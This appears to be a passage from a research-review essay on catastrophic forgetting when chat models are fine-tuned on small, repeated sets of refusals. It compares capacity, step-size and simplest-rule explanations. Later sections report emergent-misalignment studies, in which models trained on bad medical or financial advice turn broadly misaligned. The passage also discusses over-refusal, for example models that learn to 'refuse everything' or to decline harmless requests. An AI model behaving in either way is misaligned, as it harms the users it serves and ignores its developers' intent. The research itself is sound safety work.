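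The damage again peaked at a middle number of repeats. At the peak, the loss was only 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repeats, but at this stage of training even small reductions in loss take a lot of computing. The worst run of the 344-million-parameter model ended at a loss that a run without repeats would have reached with 67% of the computing. The most damaging number of repeats followed

$$R_{\text{peak}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10} \, N^{-0.96}$$

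which is about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. At 800 million parameters the formula gives 66, inside Hernandez and colleagues' range. It can't hold for very large models, though, since at about 62 billion parameters it puts the greatest damage at a single showing, which is no repetition at all.

The size of the most damaging set is harder to explain by limited capacity. It grew from about 50,000 tokens in the smallest model to 4.5 million in the largest, a ninetyfold increase, while the number of parameters grew only tenfold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models of widely varying sizes trained on invented biographies can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if they see each biography 1,000 times. A model with ten times the parameters would then have about ten times the capacity.

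The largest model's loss was about 3.0 per token, or 4.3 bits, so memorizing 4.5 million tokens would take roughly 20 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold almost 690 million. The repeated set would fill about 3% of that, yet training on it wasted a third of the computing. Models may store text much less efficiently after training on it 155 times than after 1,000, so the true share could be several times higher, but storage alone still seems too small to explain all of that waste.

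Chudnovsky and colleagues offer another mechanism, which they work out for linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line formula to data. Their model uses only some of the features that determine the answer, like someone predicting house prices from floor area without knowing the location. If one small house on an expensive street appears a hundred times in the data, the model treats its price as an effect of its floor area. The effects of location would partly cancel out across a hundred different houses, but *r* copies of one house all shift the fit in the same direction, so their contribution to the variance of the error grows with *r*² rather than *r*.

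A few copies have little influence on the formula. Very many copies of very few houses also do limited harm, because the learner fits those houses exactly and the distortion affects only their few combinations of features. The error on new data is greatest between these extremes, when the repeated set carries a lot of weight and is varied enough to distort the formula in many directions. The researchers liken the number of visible features to a model's capacity. With more features, the most harmful repeated set is larger, as in the language models. But the harm in the regression comes from learning the wrong lesson from the copies, without displacing anything the learner already knew.

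Larger models also suffered more, at least by this measure. The share of computing lost in the worst case rose from 19% at 34 million parameters to 33% at 344 million. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a similar trend when they repeated a whole pretraining corpus for up to 16 passes. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, and in the simplest version of their formula repetition adds a penalty to the loss:

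$$\text{penalty} = P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

*R* is the number of passes after the first, *N* the number of parameters, *U* the number of unique tokens, and *P* a constant fitted to the data. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty. In a more detailed version, which fits better, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

The penalty also depends on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut *P* by about 70%. If the models had been short of capacity, stronger weight decay should have increased the penalty, since it leaves them less freedom to store details.

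A defender of the capacity view could fairly reply that Lovelace and colleagues measured overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on text it has seen and on new text of the same kind. A big model overfits more because it has room to memorize, which doesn't mean that it loses what it learned earlier. Bigger models also did better overall despite overfitting more. With 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computing, a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 20.4 for a model of 700 million trained for ten. Finding out whether new knowledge displaces old requires training a model on one thing, then on another, and then testing it on the first again.

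### Models with and without room to spare

Marek and colleagues did this, and they also gave the model a reason to keep what it had learned, by adding a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay term is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token predictions and the fine-tuned model's, measured on text the original model generated. λ sets how strongly training penalizes changes in those predictions. If the model has enough capacity for both its old capabilities and the new examples, it should be able to keep both the fine-tuning loss and the replay term low. But if it still forgets under a strong penalty, limited capacity becomes a much more plausible cause.

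Their main experiment used models with 6 million parameters and text in English and Spanish. One model was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in all. The researchers then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the penalty. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve only by getting worse at English. Changing λ only changed the balance between the two languages.

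In a second test, they fine-tuned models until the models reached a fixed loss on Spanish, or for at most 100 passes. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small and heavily trained models never reached the target. Among models that began with the same loss on the pretraining text, the larger ones forgot less.

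This is the best evidence for crowding out, though it doesn't fully separate lack of room from other causes. Long pretraining may change a model in other ways, and Marek and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made models harder to fine-tune. A model that misses its target after 100 passes may be learning slowly rather than full. Marek and colleagues also inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss, without measuring stored bits. No experiment compared a small repeated set with a large fresh one, so the results concern new knowledge in general and don't isolate the effect of repetition.

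Pretraining on 17,000 tokens per parameter is realistic. Marek and colleagues estimate that 7 to 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing, but they note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 because small models are cheaper to run. If the tiny models are a guide, crowding out is most likely in small chat models trained on this much data. But learning Spanish takes far more information than learning 300 refusals, so even a nearly full model might have room for the refusals.

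The KL penalty removed most of the forgetting in less extreme conditions. The researchers pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it for several passes on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The small dataset and repeated passes make this closer to the developer's situation, although the data is mathematics rather than refusals. Plain fine-tuning taught the model the new material but made it forget some of the old. Training an adapter instead led to less learning and more forgetting. Fine-tuning with the KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as real pretraining text. In further runs, larger models forgot less with or without replay, but adding replay reduced forgetting more than adding parameters did.

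They also tested an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by fine-tuning it on around 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To produce replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and had it generate the rest. Its first outputs included the beginnings of a clinical-trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. With the KL penalty on such text, the model kept nearly all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. It therefore had room for the new material, so something other than limited capacity must have caused its forgetting under plain fine-tuning.

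This remedy may be incomplete for safety training. Such documents should help preserve the maths in the opening case, but they contain few conversations about promises to dying friends. To keep the model's way of answering such questions, a developer would probably need to include some of the model's own answers in the replay.

### The same room, different amounts of forgetting

Marek and colleagues also varied the learning rate. They pretrained 6-million-parameter models until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them until all had the same loss on Spanish. Although the models were the same size and had matching losses at the end of each stage, those pretrained with a high learning rate and fine-tuned with a low one forgot least, both with and without replay.

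Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning helped less and less. Below a certain point, halving it doubled the number of updates needed without preserving any more English. With replay, the researchers could use a high learning rate and finish quickly with little forgetting.

Fixed capacity alone can't explain these differences, because the models had the same number of parameters. A high pretraining rate could conceivably leave a model with more usable room, but the effect of the fine-tuning rate is harder to explain that way. Joshi and colleagues treat the fine-tuning rate as the main cause of forgetting. Marek and colleagues hold instead that capacity sets a lower limit on forgetting, and that the training method determines how far above that limit a model ends up.

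A model may also lose access to knowledge that hasn't been overwritten. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, restored old facts in a fine-tuned language model by removing a single direction from each weight update, which means the facts were still stored. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), forgetting depends more on how closely the new facts resemble old ones than on how many new facts there are. When the subjects of the new facts were random identifiers, unlike any real name, forgetting stayed between 0 and 4 percentage points even after a million new facts. If the new facts had been using up limited capacity, a million of them should have caused more forgetting.

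### Would earlier fine-tuning suffer first?

If new examples do displace something the model has already learned, it matters what they displace. A chat model's maths ability comes largely from a huge pretraining corpus, while how it answers moral questions may depend more on a much smaller set of fine-tuning examples. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) present a theorem from which they conclude that training on new data weakens what a model learned from a smaller dataset more than what it learned from a larger one.

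They treat the model as a compressor, as in the earlier example of Alice and Bob. It learns from a large dataset *D*₁, a smaller one *D*₂ and a still smaller addition *D*₃. The probability it gives to a response is an average over the three, weighted by their sizes:

$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}$$

Limited capacity enters through an assumption that the model can represent responses exactly only down to a certain depth, meaning a certain number of tokens, which increases with its size. The theorem concerns how well the model compresses the first two datasets as *D*₃ grows. It states that compression of *D*₂ changes faster than compression of *D*₁ by a factor of roughly

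$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If *D*₁ had a trillion tokens and *D*₂ a billion, the smaller dataset would be about a thousand times as sensitive. The larger dataset makes up nearly all of the average, so a small addition hardly changes how well the average fits that dataset.

The proof assumes that the three datasets are independent and that the probabilities of their responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues say the Pareto assumption is the theory's main limitation. The independence assumption is just as doubtful here, since a new set of refusals would probably overlap with the refusals and moral advice in earlier fine-tuning.

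A more serious problem is that Ji and colleagues interpret an improvement in fit as damage. They measure compression as log *M* minus the length of the compressed data relative to the original, where *M* is the number of possible responses, so a higher value means shorter code and a better fit. In their theorem, this value rises for both datasets. For *D*₂, their assumptions imply a slight improvement, because an unrelated third dataset gives some probability to responses that are rare or absent in the large dataset. The theorem may still show that the model's fit to a small dataset is more sensitive to new data, but it does not show that the fit gets worse.

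It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers fine-tune in sequence. Joint training is closer to fine-tuning with replay from both earlier datasets. The idea that a model's character is at greater risk than its maths is therefore still a guess. A developer could test it by asking the model about both broken promises and competition maths, before and after the refusal training.

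## The view that large updates, not lack of room, cause forgetting

A model with plenty of spare capacity can still forget, because nothing in the ordinary fine-tuning loss protects its old answers. On this view, forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs on old inputs. Developers can limit that movement by taking smaller training steps or by choosing training responses closer to what the model would already write. Supporters can still accept that capacity sometimes matters. Marek and colleagues, for instance, found that low learning rates reduce forgetting unless the model is nearly at capacity.

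Most of the evidence comes from training on subjects such as chemistry, tool use and law. Refusing harmful prompts appears mainly as an existing ability that this training might damage, so applying the results to training on a set of refusals is an extrapolation.

### Similar gains, very different losses

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on three tasks: answering chemistry questions (2,674 examples), choosing the right software tool and its inputs (4,046), and answering questions from the American bar exam (1,501). Each run made two passes over the examples. They tested nine abilities the model already had: writing code, following instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, maths, resisting jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around safety training), and refusing harmful requests.

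Developers usually keep the settings that give the best score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues instead chose among 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size by adding the gain to the change in old abilities:

$$U = (A_{\text{new}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{new}}^{\text{before}}) + (A_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}} - A_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}})$$

Here *A*<sub>new</sub> is accuracy on the new task and *A*<sub>old</sub> is average accuracy on the nine old abilities.

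The tool-use task shows why the choice matters. In a comparison that used six benchmarks of older abilities, two runs of plain SFT gave these results:

| | Before training | Higher rate, batches of 64 | Lower rate, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 41.2% | 67.4% | 66.3% |
| Average of six older benchmarks | 65.0% | 54.3% | 63.5% |
| Following instructions | 73.3% | 40.1% | 69.9% |
| General knowledge | 71.8% | 70.5% | 71.6% |

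The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on the new tool-use task, a difference of one question on a 97-question test, but retained 9.27 points more of the old skills. A developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the more damaging run.

The gentler run also made about four times as many updates (roughly 506 against 126), each at a fifth of the learning rate. Based on the sum of the learning rates over all updates, it could have moved the weights about 80% as far as the other run. The number of updates therefore can't explain the damage, and the size of each step looks more important.

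Gentle settings did not always prevent forgetting. On the bar exam, the SFT run that did best on the joint criterion gained 23.3 points but lost an average of 9.9 points on old abilities, with a drop of about 19 points in maths. When Joshi and colleagues allowed an average loss of no more than 3 points, SFT gained at most 7.3 points.

The model mostly lost the ability to write a valid answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on free-form writing tests, including code, maths and refusals, fell by about 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8. If training had erased the underlying knowledge, we would expect the fixed-option scores to fall further, though the two groups of tests cover different abilities.

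A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, which Joshi and colleagues take as evidence that limited capacity alone does not explain forgetting. But the larger model forgot less, as the capacity view predicts. Its best SFT runs by the joint criterion lost 1.3, 1.6 and 5.3 points on the three tasks, compared with 1.4, 2.8 and 9.9 for the smaller model. The two tool-use runs are better evidence for their claim, because only the settings differed between them. A defender of the capacity view could still object that the model might have memorized more in the damaging run, since similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar training loss.

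### Why long steps cost more

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) answered this objection in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* by comparing runs at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. This data is closer to safety demonstrations than chemistry data is. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates scored worse on six tests of general ability.

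The researchers also measured the angle between each model's internal representations before and after training. During the first hundred updates, this angle grew roughly in proportion to the length of each step, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly than step length. Suppose a step of length *s* lowers the loss by *s* − *s*²/2. A step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.095, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The longer step turns the representations ten times as far but lowers the loss only about five times as much. A model that reaches its target loss in long steps therefore ends up further from where it began.

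The total distance that the weights move during fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Joshi and colleagues tried three measures of this distance, and none distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Galician. Plain SFT lowered the model's average score on four general benchmarks by 14.3 points, and adding an L2 penalty on the weights increased the drop to 18.6 points. A small learning rate reduced it to 0.7. "Large updates" therefore accurately describes the cause only if it means large individual steps or large changes in what the model does.

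The small learning rate led to smaller gains in Galician. Judges preferred the model's answers to the original model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% after ordinary SFT.

### Are outside demonstrations to blame?

Other researchers also attribute forgetting to movement in the model's outputs, but they think the main cause is where the training responses come from. SFT is off-policy, which means the model trains on responses someone else wrote. In on-policy training, it learns from responses it has just produced. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy. The model writes several answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

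Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with refusal A 30% of the time, refusal B 10% of the time, and dangerous help the other 60%. Training that rewards any refusal can keep the two refusals in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is then log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. If a developer instead trains the model to give only refusal B, the divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both trained models always refuse, but the second has moved much further from the original. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives the smallest such divergence of any distribution that is always correct.

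Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small image network that could recognize digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Reinforcement learning damaged its recognition of clothing less than SFT on arbitrary correct labels did, but SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs did even less damage. Those labels were fixed in advance, so on-policy training can't be the only way to avoid forgetting. It seems to help because it tends to find solutions close to the original network. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why larger shifts on the new task disrupt old knowledge, and list limited capacity as one possible reason.

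In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on larger language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general-knowledge questions. SFT on a larger model's answers raised accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference in most of their tests, so they attribute the lack of forgetting to the on-policy data.

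In their experiments, each model still forgot a lot when they had it answer the training questions once and then fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. A 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points this way, more than the 28.9 it lost after training on the larger model's answers. Forgetting fell sharply only when the model wrote new answers at the start of every pass.

Self-distillation is meant to get the same benefit from a fixed set of demonstrations. The teacher is a copy of the model that sees the demonstration in its prompt. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, checked whether this copy makes a good teacher. On a tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the problems, and the copy solved all of them. The copy's outputs had a KL divergence of 0.68 from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

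One of their experiments resembles training a reasoning model on curt refusals. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions whose answers included no reasoning. SFT shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. But self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned less from it than from SFT because the model made poor use of the demonstrations.

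Joshi and colleagues answered the on-policy account by rerunning its experiments with different settings. They first reproduced the severe forgetting in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which gained 9.3 points on the new task and lost 33.0 on the others. They then cut the learning rate to a fifth of its original value and the batch size from 128 to 16. The gain rose to 12.1 points, about the same as with GRPO, and the other tasks improved by half a point. Chen and colleagues had reported that a lower learning rate did not reach the same accuracy even after ten passes, but they used large batches. Smaller batches allow more updates per pass, which may explain the different result.

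Self-distillation can also cause catastrophic forgetting if the learning rate is too high. But it tolerates a wider range of rates than SFT, and on the bar exam it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, a larger gain and a smaller loss than SFT's. GRPO also still outperformed SFT on some tasks, especially with the smaller Llama. Training on outside demonstrations therefore doesn't make severe forgetting inevitable, but it leaves the developer less room for error. On some tasks, SFT didn't match the alternatives at any setting Joshi and colleagues tried.

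### Why longer pretraining can make a model fragile

The same fine-tuning can do more damage to a model that has had more pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but about 2 to 3% worse afterwards, at the level of a version with half as much pretraining. The researchers did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

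The capacity view's obvious explanation is that the small model was nearly full. To look for another cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to the models with longer pretraining. Noise contains no examples to memorize, so new knowledge can't have displaced the old. A defender of the capacity view could reply that a fuller model uses more of its weights, so noise can do more damage. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can become more fragile without having anything new to store.

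A simplified linear model shows how this might happen. It learns features of the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² of error, but it also gives noise another way to do harm. With *d* dimensions and noise of variance γ², the net change in error is

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

Suppose that 2*d*γ² is 0.1. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 removes 0.25 of error and adds only 0.05 once the noise arrives. Learning a later feature of strength 0.05 removes 0.0025 but adds 0.005, so total error rises. With larger disturbances, this net harm begins earlier. Consistent with this, Springer and colleagues found that lower fine-tuning rates can delay the damage, though the model sometimes learns the new task less well.

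Rofin and colleagues trace the fragility to how developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. This lets the model settle where the loss is sharp, meaning it rises steeply if the weights move in certain directions. A fine-tuning step that would be harmless in a flatter region can then damage the model. If they are right, two chat models of the same size and quality could be affected differently by fine-tuning on the same 300 refusals because of how their pretraining ended.

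### Holding the old outputs in place

If this view is right, adding a loss term that penalizes changes to the model's old outputs should prevent forgetting. The penalty Marek and colleagues applied to self-generated text worked well, but other results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a KL penalty eliminated forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one set of new facts. With the penalty, the same model still lost maths ability when the new facts were biomedical, and three larger models also forgot. How well such a penalty works probably depends heavily on which text it covers.

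Replaying ordinary pretraining text is a simpler remedy, and it can also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) pretrained models of 150 million parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data lowered the loss on unseen examples of the new material. At best, the improvement was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much of that material. When they fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

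If old and new material competed for limited space in a model, more of the old should leave less room for the new. These models probably had room to spare, so the result doesn't rule out such competition in a model with less. Kotha and Liang measured only performance on the new task, not retention. They also found that replay helps most when the new material is rare in earlier training. A chat model has already seen many refusals, so replay might do less to improve its refusals than to protect everything else.

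In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) combine the unchanged fine-tuned model with the original. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model reads that answer before writing the final one. Across 19 pairs of models for maths, coding and nutrition, fine-tuning had lowered scores on general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. Combining the models recovered 94.2% of that loss and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning.

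The original model wrote the final answers, so this result does not show that the fine-tuned models still had their old abilities. The models trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal had learned a response format and used it where it didn't belong. One gave a carbohydrate value for "Hello, world!". Another recognized that a request had nothing to do with food 99.6% of the time before training and 10.7% after. A model trained on refusals might similarly decline to explain how to blow up a balloon, but Tang and colleagues did not test refusals. Their instructions tell the original model to trust the first answer unless it contains concrete errors, so that model might repeat an unnecessary refusal.

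### What thirty passes would add

Thirty passes over 300 refusals produce 9,000 updates, many of which push in similar directions. If every update had length η and pointed the same way, the weights would move 9,000η. If the directions were unrelated, most of the movement would cancel, leaving a typical distance of about √9,000 × η, or 95η. Real training falls in between. The refusals share apologies and stock phrases, and each pass repeats the same details, whereas the details of 9,000 different refusals would partly cancel out.

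Memorization slows this build-up because it shrinks the gradients. But AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so the steps shrink less than the gradients. Late passes could therefore keep moving the weights after the model has almost nothing left to learn, unless the developer lowers the learning rate.

There is little direct evidence on extra passes. Joshi and colleagues added a third pass at low learning rates on the chemistry task, which brought a slight gain with little change in retention. They also observed that catastrophic forgetting begins early in training, so cutting the number of passes would not have prevented it. In Chen and colleagues' ten-pass test, the model trained at a low rate still forgot less than one trained at a high rate. These results suggest that too high a learning rate will cause much of the forgetting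 in the first few passes, while a low rate may allow several more passes without much forgetting. Neither group tried thirty passes or trained on refusals.

This view also suggests separating repeated prompts from repeated responses. The developer could keep the same 300 harmful requests but have the model write new responses before each pass, keeping only the refusals. The model would still practise refusing each request thirty times, but it would no longer be trained towards one fixed wording. If training on wording the model didn't write is a large part of the problem, this should preserve more of its maths and moral reasoning than thirty passes over the original refusals, even with the same number of updates and learning rate.

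## The view that training settles on the simplest rule that fits

A model can reproduce 300 refusals of harmful requests by refusing to help with serious harm, by refusing whatever sounds alarming, or by refusing everything. On this view, training settles on the rule that is cheapest to learn, and damage spreads when that rule is broader than the one the developer had in mind. "Always do this" tends to be cheaper than "do this only here", because the narrow rule needs a condition as well as the behaviour:

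$$L(\text{narrow rule}) = L(\text{behaviour}) + L(\text{condition})$$

In a two-part code, adding a condition to a rule takes extra bits, which can be offset only if the condition improves the predictions. If every training example meets the condition, it improves no predictions, so the general rule has the shorter total code length. This would be true even for a model with plenty of spare capacity trained in small steps.

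### Bad medical advice, narrow and general

The main evidence comes from fine-tuning on bad advice, not on refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared a general solution, in which a model behaves badly everywhere, with a narrow one, in which it behaves badly only in its training domain. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

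The narrow solution was surprisingly hard to get. The researchers mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model became broadly misaligned even when bad medical advice was only a sixth of the data. Broad misalignment fell to zero only when they diluted the bad advice about twelve to one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty worked better. The researchers had another model rewrite the medical examples as parallel questions in other domains, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. They then penalized any change in the fine-tuned model's predictions on those examples, much as Marek and colleagues did with self-generated text.

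With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could learn the narrow behaviour, but ordinary training led it to the general one. Many passes over a few unique examples also sometimes produced a narrow model. With a weaker penalty, some models looked narrow until the researchers scaled up the learned weights, which brought the broad misalignment back.

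### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and Turner's team then tested whether the general solution was easier for training to find and keep. They trained each solution in three forms: a single vector added to the model's internal activations, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. All three acted on one layer in the middle of the model.

The researchers defined efficiency as how low the loss was for a given parameter norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They multiplied the learned weights by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical training data each time. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions.

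For stability, they mixed noise into the learned weights *x*:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

Here *y* is noise at right angles to *x*, and ε sets how much of it to add. For example, at ε = 0.6, the result is 0.8 times the original weights plus 0.6 times the noise. At any given noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's.

Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. The models went back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

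The narrow models' higher loss is weaker evidence than their return to the general solution. Any extra term in the loss can pull a model away from the best fit to its training data, so we would expect a penalized model to fit somewhat worse whatever rule it had learned. Without the penalty, the models could have improved their medical answers and stayed narrow, but they returned to the general solution instead.

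Zhang and colleagues looked for a better narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but spread less misalignment. On tests with at least 200 questions, the largest such difference in misalignment was about 4 points on a 100-point scale. This supports the view, though only for one model and one dataset.

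The general solution had a smaller parameter norm than the narrow solution for a given fit, but it moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from the original, as measured by KL divergence. A developer who tries to keep updates small by limiting only how far the weights move might therefore encourage the broader rule.

### Why a condition might be expensive

The researchers have suggested a reason why "if medical" is hard to learn. Suppose a model has a general tendency to give bad advice, and a narrow model adds a gate that switches this tendency on for medical questions. If the gate fails to switch it on for a medical question, the narrow model gives the bad answer a very low probability, which makes the loss very high.

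Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. The narrow model does better on 95 questions out of 100, giving the answer a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.051. On the other five, the gate stays shut and the narrow model gives the answer a probability of only 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. Its average loss is 0.279, more than twice the general model's.

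There is a good objection to this hypothesis. Language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, and since all the training questions are medical, a gate could also open whenever the model was in doubt without raising the training loss. A defender could reply that even slight doubt raises the loss. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and if the model is only 95% sure that it is medical, the probability of the training answer falls from 0.9 to about 0.855 and the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.157. If that is right, narrow models should have their highest losses on borderline medical questions, which researchers could check.

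The gate also doesn't explain why "be bad" is a single simple rule. Soligo and Turner's team found that the general direction affected the model's predictions of pretraining text more than the narrow direction did. This is plausible because stories and arguments contain many villains but few people who behave badly only when the subject is medicine.

### Parameter norm is only a stand-in

The view is about description length, but the efficiency test measured parameter norm. The two agree only under a particular code. If Alice encodes each weight change *w*ᵢ as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, at a fixed precision, the message takes

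$$L(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} + \text{constant}$$

bits, so a smaller norm does mean a shorter message. With another code, the ranking can reverse. A thousand changes of 0.01 have a norm of about 0.32, and a single change of 1 has a norm of 1, but the single change is much easier to describe if Alice only has to list the weights that changed. Abudy, Well and colleagues' small networks showed the practical side of this problem, since penalties on weight size drove them away from the solutions with the shortest descriptions.

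The noise test is arguably closer to measuring description length. If a solution still works with twice as much noise in every weight, Alice can round the weights to a grid twice as coarse and save one bit per weight. But the researchers did not convert either result into bits, so nobody knows whether the general rule is shorter, or by how much.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a similar gap in explanations of why neural networks generalize. Classical learning theory has a proof that links simplicity to generalization, but it concerns the simplicity of whole classes of models. Newer explanations rely on a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the data perfectly, and the proof does not cover that preference.

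### What a set of refusals would teach

Applying this argument to refusals is an inference, because Soligo and Turner's team did not train on any. On this view, we would expect a model fine-tuned only on refusals to over-refuse, because no example in its training set rules out "refuse everything".

The opposite kind of training gives some support for the inference. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing in specific domains, such as cybersecurity, and found that this too could cause misalignment in other domains. A change in refusal behaviour can evidently be part of a broader change in the model.

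But a chat model already refuses some requests and answers others, so it doesn't have to learn when to refuse from scratch. Training on refusals it would have given anyway, in nearly the same words, changes it little. The change comes from refusals of requests it used to answer and from unfamiliar wording. Every example of bad medical advice, by contrast, goes against what the model would normally say, so training on refusals may well spread less to its other behavior.

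Adding contrast examples, which pair harmless requests with helpful answers, would make the rule "refuse everything" fit the training data less well. Suppose that learning the condition "only if harmful" takes 60 bits, and that a model without it needs 10 extra bits to encode each helpful answer. Over a single pass, learning the condition saves bits once there are seven contrast examples. Over thirty passes, one contrast example would require 300 extra bits, but if the model could memorize it as an exception in 40 bits, that would take fewer bits than learning the condition. Memorizing two examples would take 80 bits, so learning the condition would take fewer. Repetition can therefore reduce the number of contrast examples needed to teach the condition, but it can't make one example enough.

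The choice of contrast examples also matters. An example that answers a question about baking bread counts against the rule "refuse everything" but fits "refuse whatever sounds alarming". An example that answers a question about how to kill a frozen computer program counts against both rules.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested contrast examples on bad advice. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several harmful datasets and added ordinary instruction-following examples equal to 5% of the data. For the medical dataset, the results were:

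| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty on the training examples | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 5% random benign examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% selected benign examples, without refusals | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The researchers selected examples whose answers broadly misaligned models predicted much worse than the original model did. On this view, the general rule wastes the most bits on these examples, so it makes sense that they worked best. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, which the researchers filtered out because including them led to more incoherent answers to general questions.

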